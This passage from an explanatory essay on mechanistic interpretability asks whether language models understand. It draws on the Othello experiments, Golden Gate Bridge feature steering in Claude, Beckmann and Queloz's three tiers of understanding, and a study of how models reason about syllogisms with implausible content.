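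Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models may have the same internal disorder, and that it may limit how well they generalise, create and keep learning. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the trained network had only one picture to reproduce, and nothing in its training rewarded it for representing the mouth as something that can open. A language model is trained on text in which the same people, places and rules appear in many contexts, which should favour representing them separately more strongly. The experiment does show that a network can produce a perfect output with hardly any of the structure that the output seems to display.

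### How much structure is enough

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding, each of which depends on a different kind of internal organisation.

| Tier | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature that links many descriptions of the same thing | A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
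| State of the world | Links between features that represent facts, sometimes updated as things change | A network that keeps track of an Othello board |
| Principled | A compact mechanism that produces many facts from one rule | The trigonometric method for modular addition |

Finding a structure inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. A researcher may be able to read a board position from a network that doesn't rely on it. Researchers can test for use by changing the structure and checking whether the model's output changes to match. In the Othello experiments, they changed the network's representation of a disc from one colour to the other, and the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Anthropic's researchers turned up Claude's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, and Claude answered a question about its physical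 form by saying that it was the bridge.

Finding such a structure doesn't show how often the model uses it. The Othello network seemed to use its internal representation of the board less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then. Merullo and colleagues removed the weights that mattered only for particular inputs, a rough way to separate general mechanisms from memorised material in what Beckmann and Queloz call a model's "motley mix". This suppressed word-for-word recitation and recall of facts but left logical reasoning largely intact.

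A more basic limit is how little of a model's computation has been explained. The most complete explanations are of toy networks, and Anthropic's method recovers only a fraction of what Claude computes, even for a short prompt. Explaining how a model adds two small numbers is also much easier than explaining how it would find a step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Researchers also disagree about what they would need to find inside a model to conclude that it understands. Melanie Mitchell and other critics regard language models as collections of heuristics and conclude that they lack true intelligence. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a fixed procedure can still embody a grasp of structure, and that people use heuristics too. They accept that mixing such procedures with heuristics makes models less trustworthy, because models do much less than people to override their shortcuts and look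 for a simpler principle. Experiments on a circuit cannot settle how compact or general it must be before the word "understanding" applies. Under the definition used here, it must be general enough to handle the altered questions that someone has specified.

Internal evidence is most useful when it predicts a failure that nobody had thought to test. Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit in language models that correctly processes logical form, and other mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible and can override it. Such a model may do well on ordinary syllogisms but should have trouble with valid ones about absurd things. For example, if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions. This conclusion follows as long as apples exist, but models are less likely to accept it than an equally valid argument that apples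 are fruits.
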